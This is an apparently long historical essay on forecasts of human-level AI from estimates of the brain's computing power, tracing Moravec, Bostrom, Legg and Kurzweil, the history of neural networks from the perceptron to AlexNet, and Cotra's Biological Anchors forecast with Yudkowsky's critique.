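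Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, wrote in his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* at the end of 2009 that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more. He thought the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms, though more computing power would still help by speeding up the search and making less efficient algorithms usable. His most likely year for roughly human-level AI was 2025, his average was 2028, and he was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

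Legg based this mostly on neuroscience and machine learning. The brain appeared to use temporal difference learning, a method also used to train computer programs by reward. He considered the cortex the hard part and doubted that neuroscientists would explain it soon, but he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models able to fill its role. The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on the post, asked how he could be 90% confident when other experts, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both fields had similar estimates, but admitted that his choice of whom to ask had probably biased the sample.

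At the end of 2011 Legg kept his dates and added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. By the end of 2019 separate programs had learned each of these, but no single program did all of them well. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports a more recent forecast, in which "minimal AGI" means an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg expects the full range of human abilities to take another three to six years.

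### Estimates that differ by a factor of millions

An obvious objection to these forecasts is that they relied on conflicting estimates of the brain's computing power. Bostrom noted in 2005 that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, which was 2.6 times Moravec's estimate for the brain. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (Schmidhuber, 2006) cited frequent estimates that the best supercomputers had about 1% of the brain's raw power. If those estimates referred to Blue Gene/L, they put the brain's power about 260 times higher than Moravec did.

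More detailed simulation raises the figure further. The Blue Brain project, which started in 2005, planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in real time on a computer doing 2.28 × 10^13 operations a second. Bostrom scaled this up to about 2 × 10^19 for a whole brain, although using the 10^11 neurons from his own earlier estimate gives 2 × 10^20.

The usual reply is that, if computing power grows exponentially, a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power makes only a small error in the forecast date. Bostrom wrote that raising his upper limit tenfold would add only three to five years. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, or 3.3 years at one doubling a year and 5 years at one every 18 months.

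A personal computer performed 10^8 operations a second in 1999. If that speed doubles every 18 months, personal computers will match Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10^14 operations a second, in 2029. A tenfold error in his estimate moves the date by five years, to 2024 if the estimate is too high or 2034 if it is too low. The table shows the delay in years for larger errors and other doubling times.

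| Estimate too low by | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every 4 years (Solomonoff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 15 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 | 30 | 80 |

The reply is sound for errors of a factor of ten or a hundred on a steep trend, but much weaker for the full range of published estimates, where the delay is longer than the period most of the forecasts covered. It also depends on the trend continuing. Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 15 years, yet reaching his upper limit for the brain's computing power required the trend to continue for up to 26.

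The amount of money available matters in the same way. A $10 million computer costs 10,000 times as much as a $1,000 one. At 18 months per doubling, that factor corresponds to 20 years of hardware improvement, the interval between Moravec's two dates in *Mind Children*.

### When the hardware arrived

Computers reached the speed Moravec had forecast before his deadlines. A $6 million computer passed 10 trillion operations a second in 2004, six years before his deadline for a $10 million one. Legg reported in 2009 that a personal computer with two high-end graphics cards could run at about the same speed. In 2017 a single $699 card, Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, performed 11 trillion operations a second, 13 years before Moravec's deadline for reaching 10 trillion for $1,000.

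Hardware reached his 1998 target in the middle of the 2020s, the decade he had named. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022, does about 80 trillion operations a second. The RTX 5090, which has a peak of about 105 trillion, went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money.

| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Assumed price | Predicted year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
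| Solomonoff, 1985 | none given | $10 million, halving every four years | about 1995 to 2023, for near-human ability in some fields | programs reached it in mathematics by the mid-2020s, without his general theory |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million | before 2010 | 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | 2030 | 2017, on a graphics card |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s | 2025, on a graphics card, after inflation |
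| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 | best supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 | best supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | about 2020 | $1,000 bought about 0.3% of it in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | about 2020 | $1,000 bought about 0.5% of it in 2025 |
| Legg, 2009 | none given | none given | 2025 (most likely), 2028 (average), for human-level AI | range runs to 2036 |

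The successes depend on counting the price of the card alone, without the rest of the computer, and its peak speed for simple arithmetic done in parallel. Moravec's MIPS measured general-purpose computers. By that measure, a desktop processor with 16 cores, 5 billion cycles a second and four instructions per cycle does 320 billion instructions a second, about one three-hundredth of his target. In the peer commentary Moravec agreed with Clemmensen that specialised chips could help and gave graphics hardware as a strong example, but he thought the advantage "may be fleeting". His forecast came true because the advantage lasted.

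Memory fell far short of Moravec's forecast. He estimated the brain's memory at one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, and expected computers to keep their ratio of one megabyte per MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less. 100 terabytes of disk storage is affordable, but disks are much too slow for a program that has to read all its memory every second.

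### From running speed to ability

Moravec's forecasts for robotics, his own field, could be tested early. In 1991 he thought a robot needed a billion operations a second, and "the brain power of a reptile", to work in homes and factories. In 1999 he still expected robots as big as people to be dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage by 2010. No such general-purpose robot was on the market by then, although personal computers had reached about a billion operations a second around 2000.

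Bostrom argued in 1998 that AI had stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s because its computers were far too weak, and that this obstacle would soon disappear. In 2005 he recorded that the supercomputer Blue Gene/L had passed the lower limit for the brain's computing power, but added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

Most of these forecasters did not foresee where the missing method would come from. Bostrom expected researchers to copy the brain's learning rules, and wrote that backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers of today's language models use backpropagation to train networks with billions of parameters. *Mind Children* hardly mentions neural networks, which *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* finds odd, since the brain's computing power matters most to someone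 who plans to build something like a brain. The review suggests that ignoring methods may have helped Moravec, because methods change unpredictably while a price trend can last for decades. Legg came closest, guessing that machine learning would supply a substitute for the cortex.

With the right method, running a capable program takes less computing speed than most of the estimates allowed. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed the five-minute Turing test, needs about 810 billion operations per token. At five tokens a second, somewhat faster than speech, that is 4 × 10^12 operations a second, less than half of Moravec's 1988 estimate. An RTX 5090 is 25 times as fast as that, but the model's parameters would need 25 times its memory. This does not show that Moravec measured the brain correctly, because LLaMa does not see or control a body, and he thought that work took up most of the brain. Eliezer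 Yudkowsky later criticized a newer biological estimate, arguing that brains and computers use their operations too differently for the comparison to help.

The forecasts' larger omission is training. The 3.8 × 10^25 operations that Meta used to train LLaMa would take about 11,500 years on an RTX 5090 and 4,600 on Blue Gene/L. Someone who owned a brain-equivalent computer in 2005 and knew exactly how to build a language model still could not have trained LLaMa.

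Moravec anticipated part of this in 1998, when he wrote that robots need not each learn for themselves as animals do, because a factory could train one program on a large computer and copy the result into thousands of cheap machines. He suggested that the factory might need a supercomputer 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's computer. If the robot's computer performs 10^14 operations a second, the factory's would perform 10^17, and training LLaMa on it would take 12 years.

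## Neural networks before and after adequate hardware, 1956 to 2012

Most people who forecast AI from the brain's computing power paid little attention to artificial neural networks, although the method was already old. Researchers had simulated networks on IBM computers in the 1950s, and by 1960 a team in Buffalo had built one with motors and photocells. But no neural network clearly beat every rival method at recognising objects in photographs until 2012.

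An artificial neuron, or unit, multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. The simplest kind outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. With weights of 2 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5, the inputs 1 and 0 give a total of 2 and an output of 1, while the inputs 0 and 1 give a total of −1 and an output of 0. A layer is a group of units that work on the same inputs, and a network feeds the outputs of one layer into the next. Training a network means changing its weights until it gives the right answers.

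### Perceptrons on a computer and in hardware

A year after helping to write the Dartmouth proposal, Nathaniel Rochester worked with Holland and other colleagues to simulate networks of a few dozen to a few hundred neurons on IBM computers (*Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain*, 1956). They were testing the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that neurons which often fire together become linked in groups, which he called cell assemblies. Groups formed in a network that started with no organisation, but they did not yet act as the theory required. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt gave these inconclusive results little weight, because Hebb had specified his theory so loosely that the programmers had to supply much of it.

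Rosenblatt, of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had proposed his own model of the brain, the perceptron, in 1957. In its basic form, sensory units respond to light, each association unit receives signals from a random selection of sensory units, and response units give the answer. Only the weights between the association and response units change. When the answer is wrong, the trainer adjusts the weights of the association units that were active, moving their sum towards the right answer. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of those weights solves the task, this procedure will find one.

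In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, I. J. Good complained that nobody had properly reported the perceptron experiments. He had heard a rumour that a perceptron could tell squares from circles, and thought it plausible, since a machine that has seen enough squares will have seen one that covers nearly the same area as the next one it is shown. He also warned that relying on simulation alone could require a very large number of experiments. Correct theorems would reduce that number, but Good understood that Rosenblatt had withdrawn the theorems he had published so far.

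In 1960, Rosenblatt published the results of his perceptron simulations on an IBM 704. A perceptron with 500 association units learned to tell squares from circles with 99.8% accuracy after 10,000 training images. Each image took 3 seconds, so training took more than eight hours. With 1,000 association units, each image took 15 seconds. He wrote that as the number of connections grows, the burden on a digital computer "soon becomes excessive".

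One way round this was to build the network as a physical machine. The Mark I Perceptron had 400 photocells, 512 association units and eight response units, and it stored each adjustable weight as the position of a small electric motor. It was also slow. In the *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual*, Hay, Lynch and Smith (1960) told operators to allow about ten minutes for the motors to stop during one stage of erasing the memory, and about as long for the next stage. In one mode, operators had to wait ten seconds to be sure the machine had finished responding to an image.

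By 1962 Rosenblatt considered the motors and the hand-wired panel of connections "intolerable solutions for very large systems". A large machine needed a cheap part that could store a changeable weight, and a cheap way to wire thousands of these parts together. He was less worried about ordinary computers. They were short of speed and fast memory, but he could study most problems at a smaller scale on an IBM 704 or 7090, and he thought researchers had not yet reached the limits of useful simulation. His next machine, Tobermory, filled a room and stored 12,000 weights in magnetic cores. His team worked on it from 1961 to 1967, by which time ordinary computers could simulate a network faster.

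Rosenblatt also lacked an efficient way to train the connections into the association units, which the Mark I left fixed, and he listed this among his open problems. The book has a section on "back-propagating" corrections from the output towards the input, but his units were all-or-nothing. In such a network, a small change to an early weight usually has no effect on the output, so he couldn't use the output to work out which direction was better. He concluded that a training rule might need some randomness to be sure of reaching a solution. A faster computer would have let him try more random changes, but he still would have had no way to work out which ones to make.

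### The limits of one trainable layer

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out what networks like Rosenblatt's could not do. The best-known example is that a single unit cannot output 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose the unit has weights *a* and *b* and outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is greater than a threshold *t*. The output must be 0 when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative. It must be 1 when only one input is 1, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, and the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. No weights work, so more computing time would not help.

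An association unit connected to both inputs solves this small problem. Minsky and Papert proved that the same remedy requires many more connections for larger ones. For example, a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points in a picture is odd or even only if at least one association unit is connected to every point. Minsky and Papert were more cautious about machines, writing that nobody yet knew how much parallel computers could speed up calculation in general.

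If a network's earlier layers can learn, its designer does not have to guess what each unit should detect. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could solve the two-input problem, but in 1969 researchers had no good way to train them.

### Backpropagation and what it costs

Backpropagation supplies the missing training rule. It calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, starting at the output and moving back one layer at a time. In a chain of two units that pass on their totals unchanged, an input of 1, a first weight of 0.5 and a second weight of 0.8 give an output of 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the correct output is 1, the result is 0.6 too low.

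- The second weight multiplies a value of 0.5, so raising it by a small amount raises the output by half that amount.
- The first weight passes through the second, so raising it raises the output by 0.8 times as much.
- Each weight moves by the error times its effect times a step size, here 0.5. The second rises by 0.15 to 0.95, and the first by 0.24 to 0.74.

The output is now 0.95 × 0.74, or about 0.70, and the error has halved. Repeating the procedure brings the output closer to 1. In a real network each unit also passes its total through a smooth curve, and the computer uses the slope of that curve to work out which direction to adjust each weight, whereas Rosenblatt's all-or-nothing units have no useful slope.

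The number of operations needed to train a network on one example depends mainly on the number of weights. A small network that reads digits from pictures of 256 points, with 30 units in the middle layer and 10 outputs, one for each digit, has 256 × 30 + 30 × 10 = 7,980 weights, leaving out the thresholds. Calculating the answer takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 15,960 operations. Sending the errors back from the outputs to the middle layer takes about 600, and correcting every weight takes another 15,960. Training on one example therefore takes about 33,000 operations, roughly four per weight. Deeper networks take about six per weight because the errors pass back through almost every weight.

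Training on 7,000 examples, each shown 20 times, takes about 4.6 billion operations. An IBM 704 could do at most 12,000 floating-point additions a second, so it would have needed at least four and a half days. Computers of the late 1950s were therefore fast enough to train a small network of this kind, but nobody knew how to do it.

Several people invented backpropagation independently. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates its invention to 1963 and its reinvention to 1976 and 1988. It became popular through a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams.

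### A digit reader of 1989, repeated in 2022

In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories used backpropagation to train a network to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. The training set had 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The network was convolutional, meaning it slid the same small detector across the whole image instead of learning a separate one for each position. This reduced the number of weights to about 9,760, although the network used them about 64,000 times per image. Training took 23 passes through the data and three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. The trained network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits, or 5%.

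Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, rebuilt the network in 2022 and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, some 3,000 times as fast as the original training run. The original images were lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. His version misread 82 of 2,007 digits. He then added newer methods one after another without enlarging the network.

| Version | Training images | Digits misread, out of 2,007 |
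|---|---|---|
| LeCun's network, 1989 | 7,291 | 102 |
| Karpathy's repetition | 7,291 | 82 |
| plus a newer error measure and update rule | 7,291 | 72 |
| plus shifting the images by up to one point | 7,291 | 43 |
| plus dropout and simpler units | 7,291 | 32 |
| Repetition with more data and no newer methods | 50,000 | 54 |
| Newer methods and more data | 50,000 | 24 |

Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, here a quarter of one layer, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one unit. The simpler units, called rectified linear units, output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

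Faster hardware alone did not reduce the number of misread digits. Newer methods removed about 60% of the errors and would have worked in 1989, although training would have taken almost 12 days instead of three. On this task, LeCun's team was therefore limited more by its methods than by computing power.

Training on more data would have taken much longer. Karpathy ran 100 passes through 50,000 images, about 30 times as many presentations as LeCun's team had used, which would have taken nearly three months on the 1989 workstation. A shortage of computing power therefore limited how much data researchers could use, even when the data existed. It also slowed the search for better methods, as it had for Moravec's vehicle, since a hundred three-day experiments take ten months on one workstation. Karpathy thought that a researcher sent back to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer to make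 further progress.

### Graphics processors and AlexNet

A neural network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. Each unit's total is independent of the others in its layer, so a machine with enough arithmetic circuits can calculate all the totals in a layer at once. An ordinary processor has only a few cores, built to carry out long, varied sequences of instructions. According to Hooker, it also loses time moving the network's many numbers to and from memory through one narrow channel.

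Graphics processors (GPUs) do the same few calculations for every point on a screen, dozens of times a second. They have hundreds of simple arithmetic circuits and fast memory for this, and the same design suits the calculations for a layer of units in a neural network. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its cards for general calculations without writing them as drawing commands.

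In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford trained networks up to 70 times as fast on a graphics card as on a dual-core processor. A network with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland reported a speed-up of roughly 40 times for backpropagation. Part of these speed-ups came from differences in programming. The same year, Intel researchers tuned 14 different calculations for both kinds of chip and found the graphics card only 2.5 times as fast on average. Intel had a commercial interest in the result because it sells ordinary processors, and few of its tests resembled a neural network. Still, comparing a tuned program with an untuned one exaggerates how much of the speed-up is due to hardware.

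Cireşan's team got a record result from an old method once the computer was fast enough. They changed very little except the scale, training a plain network with five middle layers and about 12 million weights by ordinary backpropagation on slightly distorted copies of 60,000 handwritten digits. It misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, the best result reported on that collection. Training took about 114 hours on one graphics card, and would have taken about six months at a fortieth of the speed.

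In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto changed the field with their entry in an annual contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their entry, now called AlexNet, was a convolutional network with 60 million weights. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs with two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which sold to video-game players for about $500 each. Training one network took five to six days. Each card's three gigabytes of memory limited the network's size, so the team split it between the two cards.

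An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network had an error rate of about 18% and would also have won easily. The other leading entries relied on hand-designed image features.

The amount of computation AlexNet required explains much of the wait. One forward pass takes about 720 million multiplications and as many additions. Training takes roughly three times that per image, and it went through 1.2 million images about 90 times, for a total of around 4.7 × 10^17 operations. Training LeCun's digit reader had taken about 6.4 × 10^10, so AlexNet used some 7 million times as much training compute.

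### Whether hardware or scale chose the winner

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for this reason. By her account, most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, but the processors of the time suited them badly, and the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. The specialised machines of the 1980s did not help, because their designers had favoured logic programming. Graphics cards, developed for other purposes, later turned out to suit neural networks. In one comparison she cites, Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 for a task that another team did a year later with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

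The poor match between ordinary processors and neural networks probably explains part of the wait. If a graphics card was 70 times as fast as an ordinary processor, and computing power for a given price doubled every 18 months, the mismatch delayed neural networks by about nine years. At Intel's figure of 2.5 times, the delay was about two years. Neither is close to three decades, so most of the wait was for computing power in general to become cheaper and for whatever else was missing. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

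She also argues that software held back neural networks, because Lisp and Prolog, the languages AI researchers favoured, suited logical rules and made networks awkward to write. This was more a nuisance than a barrier, since LeCun's team wrote the 1989 digit reader with a simulator that ran in Lisp.

Rosenblatt is a harder case for Sara Hooker's argument in "The Hardware Lottery" that neural networks were held back by a lack of suitable hardware. He had hardware built specially for them in 1960, but he still could not train more than one layer of a network.

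Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist known for his work on learning from rewards, gives a different account in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that general methods that use more computation eventually win by a large margin. He says researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs because it helps at first, but faster computers later let simpler methods based on search and learning overtake those programs. His examples include chess, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 2012 contest, learned features did beat hand-designed ones by a wide margin.

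AlexNet was not entirely general, however, because its design relied on human knowledge about images. Its first layer has 290,400 units, and if each had its own weight for every one of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image, the layer would have needed 44 billion weights. The designers knew that nearby points are related and that an edge looks the same anywhere in a picture, so they used only about 35,000. Sutton acknowledges this reliance, noting that modern vision networks keep the idea of convolution and little else. But in 2012 this knowledge made the problem small enough for two graphics cards.

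Sutton's claim is also hard to use for forecasting because it gives no date. Someone who believed it in 1989 would have been right to work on neural networks but would still have had to wait 23 years. Hooker's argument explains why a good idea might not succeed until hardware improves, but a bad idea looks much the same while its supporters wait for better hardware.

### Data, training methods and the 1969 book

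Hinton later gave four reasons why backpropagation had disappointed researchers in the 1980s, only one of which was strictly about hardware. Their labelled data sets were thousands of times too small, their computers were millions of times too slow, they started the weights at bad values, and they used the wrong kind of unit.

Training data was also scarce. AlexNet learned from 165 times as many images as LeCun's network, each image containing almost 600 times as many numbers. The images came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released in 2009. They had found pictures through internet search engines and paid tens of thousands of online workers to check the labels. Nobody could have assembled ImageNet that way in 1989, because there was no web to search. Progress therefore depended on cheap cameras, storage and networks as well as fast processors.

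The starting weights and the type of unit affect how well error signals travel back through a network. Each layer multiplies the signal by its weights and by the slope of its units' curve. For the S-shaped curve most common in the 1980s, that slope is never more than a quarter. With weights near 1, a signal that passes back through eight such layers shrinks to at most 1/65,536 of its size, so the early layers hardly learn. Rectified linear units have a slope of 1 whenever they are active, so they don't shrink the signal in this way. In a small test, Krizhevsky and his colleagues found that a network with these units reached the same training error six times as fast. A sixfold speedup equals about four years of hardware progress at one doubling every 18 months, and these units would have run on any computer.

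Better methods and faster machines could partly substitute for each other. Cireşan's 2010 network used the older S-shaped units and simple random starting weights, but it still set a record because the team could train it for so long.

Minsky and Papert's book probably discouraged students and funders in the 1970s, and IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026) calls scientific rivalry a key reason why almost half a century passed between the perceptron and the full power of AI. But funding was already scarce before the book appeared. The US Office of Naval Research gave Rosenblatt grants on the order of tens of thousands of dollars, while ARPA spent millions on AI. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office, had turned against brain-like approaches by the mid-1960s.

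The book also cannot explain much of the delay after 1986, when backpropagation brought researchers back to the subject. That leaves at most 17 years for it to explain, from 1969 to 1986, and for much of that period AI laboratories were limited to about 1 MIPS. LeCun's workstation ran at about 10 MIPS, so his three-day run would have taken a month on a 1 MIPS machine with no other users. More neural network researchers in the 1970s might well have popularised backpropagation earlier, but they would still have been limited to very small networks.

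### Modern networks on old machines

Hobbyists have run modern neural networks on old computers. In 2026 the ATTN-11 project trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on a PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. The network, which has 1,216 weights, learned within minutes to reverse strings of eight digits. At the end of 2024 the company EXO Labs ran a language model with 260,000 weights on a 350 MHz Pentium II computer with Windows 98, at about 39 tokens a second. In 2025 the engineer Andrew Rossignol ran one with 110 million weights on a 2005 Apple laptop, at a little under one token a second.

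These demonstrations are better evidence about running a network than about creating one. Only the PDP-11 trained its own network, on a task that a few lines of ordinary code would solve. The other two models write simple children's stories, and their makers trained them on modern graphics cards. Their training text came from TinyStories, a collection that researchers generated in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the small models depended on much larger ones. A programmer with a Pentium II in 1998 could have run the model but had no way to obtain it.

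The table estimates how long older computers would have taken to train LeCun's network and AlexNet. The Sun's speed is the speed it achieved on LeCun's task. The other speeds are peak or benchmark figures, which real programs rarely reach.

| Computer | Operations per second | Digit reader of 1989 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 (1950s) | 12,000 | 2 months | 1.2 million years |
| Sun-4/260 (1989) | 250,000 | 3 days | 60,000 years |
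| Connection Machine (1993) | 60 billion | about a second | 3 months |
| Two GTX 580 cards (2012) | 3.2 trillion | under a second | 2 days (5 to 6 in practice) |

The digit reader could have been built much earlier than it was. The 704's largest memory could have held its weights, with the images on magnetic tape, but each run would have taken two months and a hundred experiments 17 years. By the 1970s a laboratory with a PDP-10 to itself could have finished each run in a month, and someone who already knew the design would have needed only a few runs. Discovering the design would have taken far more, so the 1980s are a realistic date for the work even if backpropagation had been common knowledge in 1969.

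AlexNet could not have been trained in 1993. Its two graphics cards reached only about 30% of their peak speed during training. At the same efficiency, the world's fastest computer in 1993 would have needed almost ten months for one training run, and nobody had yet collected the 1.2 million labelled photographs used to train it.

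## The Biological Anchors forecast and how it fared, 2020 to 2026

Most forecasters who worked from the brain had estimated the compute needed to run a mind, but not to train one. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the American foundation Open Philanthropy, instead estimated when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She had in mind an economy growing by about 30% a year instead of 3%.

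Cotra used compute as a proxy for overall progress because it is easy to measure and seemed the resource most likely to hold developers back. She asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when someone could afford that much. Her "biological anchors" are six alternative answers to the first question.

### The compute a model would need

Three of the anchors start from the speed of the brain, which Cotra put at about 10^15 operations a second, ten times Moravec's 1998 figure. She guessed that a machine built with 2020 methods would need 10^16. She expected a neural network running at human speed to do between 0.1 and 1,000 operations a second for each parameter, and settled on about 30. At that rate, 10^16 operations a second implies a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, over 100 times as many as Kimi K3 has.

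Larger networks need more training examples. Cotra estimated the number at about 1,700 × *P*^0.8, where *P* is the number of parameters. For 3 × 10^14 parameters, that is about 6.5 × 10^14 examples.

Cotra was least sure how long each training example had to be. She called this length the effective horizon, the amount of experience a model must go through before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. When a model is learning to guess the next word, a second or so is enough. But Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution had selected animals for that ability one generation at a time. If training worked the same way, each example might last months or years. She thought the horizon could be shorter if people rewarded good steps without waiting for the final result, or if skills learned on short tasks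 carried over to long ones.

Training compute is then the operations per second, times the length of an example in seconds, times the number of examples. With examples of 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds, this gives 10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^35 operations. Cotra's own median for this case is 3 × 10^34, probably because she combined ranges of values instead of single ones. She also applied the formula to a model with a brain between a bee's and a mouse's that could learn an unfamiliar video game in an hour. Training it would take 2 × 10^25 operations and cost about $200 million, so she was not surprised that nobody had done it.

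The other anchors are cruder. The lifetime anchor starts with a brain doing 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which comes to 10^24 operations. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because neural networks need far more data than people do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text. The genome anchor assumes the brain's speed but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with roughly the nervous system of a nematode worm, doing 10,000 operations a second. Over 10^16 seconds they would have done 10^41 operations.

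| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computing to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 750 million parameters, examples of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
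| Neural network, long horizon | examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | more than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure is ten times the product above because Cotra assigned lower probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, had taken about 10^23 operations and cost roughly $1 million. She reasoned that if that much computation had been enough for a transformative model, some company would already have trained one.

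The three anchors with the lowest compute estimates together have 35% of the weight, so the mixture's median falls near the middle of the medium-horizon anchor. The forecast therefore depends much less on the evolution and genome anchors than it appears to from the table.

### Working out a date

Cotra turned compute into a date with three trends. She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025 and the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. A simplified version with the medium-horizon anchor goes like this:

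1. In 2025, $1 billion buys 10^9 × 4 × 10^17 = 4 × 10^26 operations.
2. The anchor requires 3 × 10^34 with 2020 methods. At one halving every 2.5 years, five years of better algorithms cut this to a quarter, or 7.5 × 10^33.
3. The gap is a factor of 19 million, or 24.2 doublings.
4. Each year, falling prices contribute 0.4 doublings, rising spending 0.5 and better algorithms 0.4. The total is 1.3, so effective compute grows about 2.5 times a year.
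5. Closing the gap takes 24.2 / 1.3 = 18.6 years, which ends in 2043.

By then the largest run would cost about $630 billion. If the American economy grows 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020, 1% of it will be only about $400 billion, and limiting the cost to that share moves the date to 2044.

Cotra's own median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. It was this late partly because she expected prices and algorithms to improve more slowly as they approached their limits, and because she allowed a 10% chance that even the evolution anchor was too low. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, her model gave transformative AI a probability of about 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100. She thought the early probabilities were too high because obstacles such as regulation might appear, and the later ones too low because researchers would have time to find other routes.

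### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

The best-known attack came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, whose *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He says the date AGI arrives depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute the job takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first.

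He compares the method to forecasting from electricity use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which a computer could first draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and brains use energy differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that a forecast based on computation looks reasonable only because people know less about that difference.

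Moravec is Yudkowsky's main example. Yudkowsky treats 2010 as Moravec's date for strong AI, although Moravec gave it as the date for the supercomputer. The example still counts against the method, because for years after the hardware arrived nobody knew what program to run on it. Later forecasters corrected Moravec by counting the computation used by evolution, and Cotra did so by counting the computation used in training. Yudkowsky thinks each fixed one mistake but kept the bad method.

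He also applied Cotra's assumption about algorithms to the past. If algorithmic progress halves the compute required every two to three years, algorithms became about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers with 2006 methods should then have been able to match any 2021 system by using 50 times its compute, which he did not believe. Cireşan's 2010 record is a partial answer, because his team succeeded with old methods and more compute, but only at reading handwritten digits.

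Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because researchers look for methods that need less compute. He quoted the writer Charles Platt's rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, which fit Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050. The rule is only approximate, since Good estimated 20 years in 1959 and Legg less than 20 in 2009.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism concerned assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how transformative AI would be developed. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes, he explained why he still valued the forecast. He argued that training one gigantic model is a crude and expensive way to build AI. If it would work, the year someone can afford it is a rough upper limit on when AI arrives, and better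 ideas can only make it arrive sooner.

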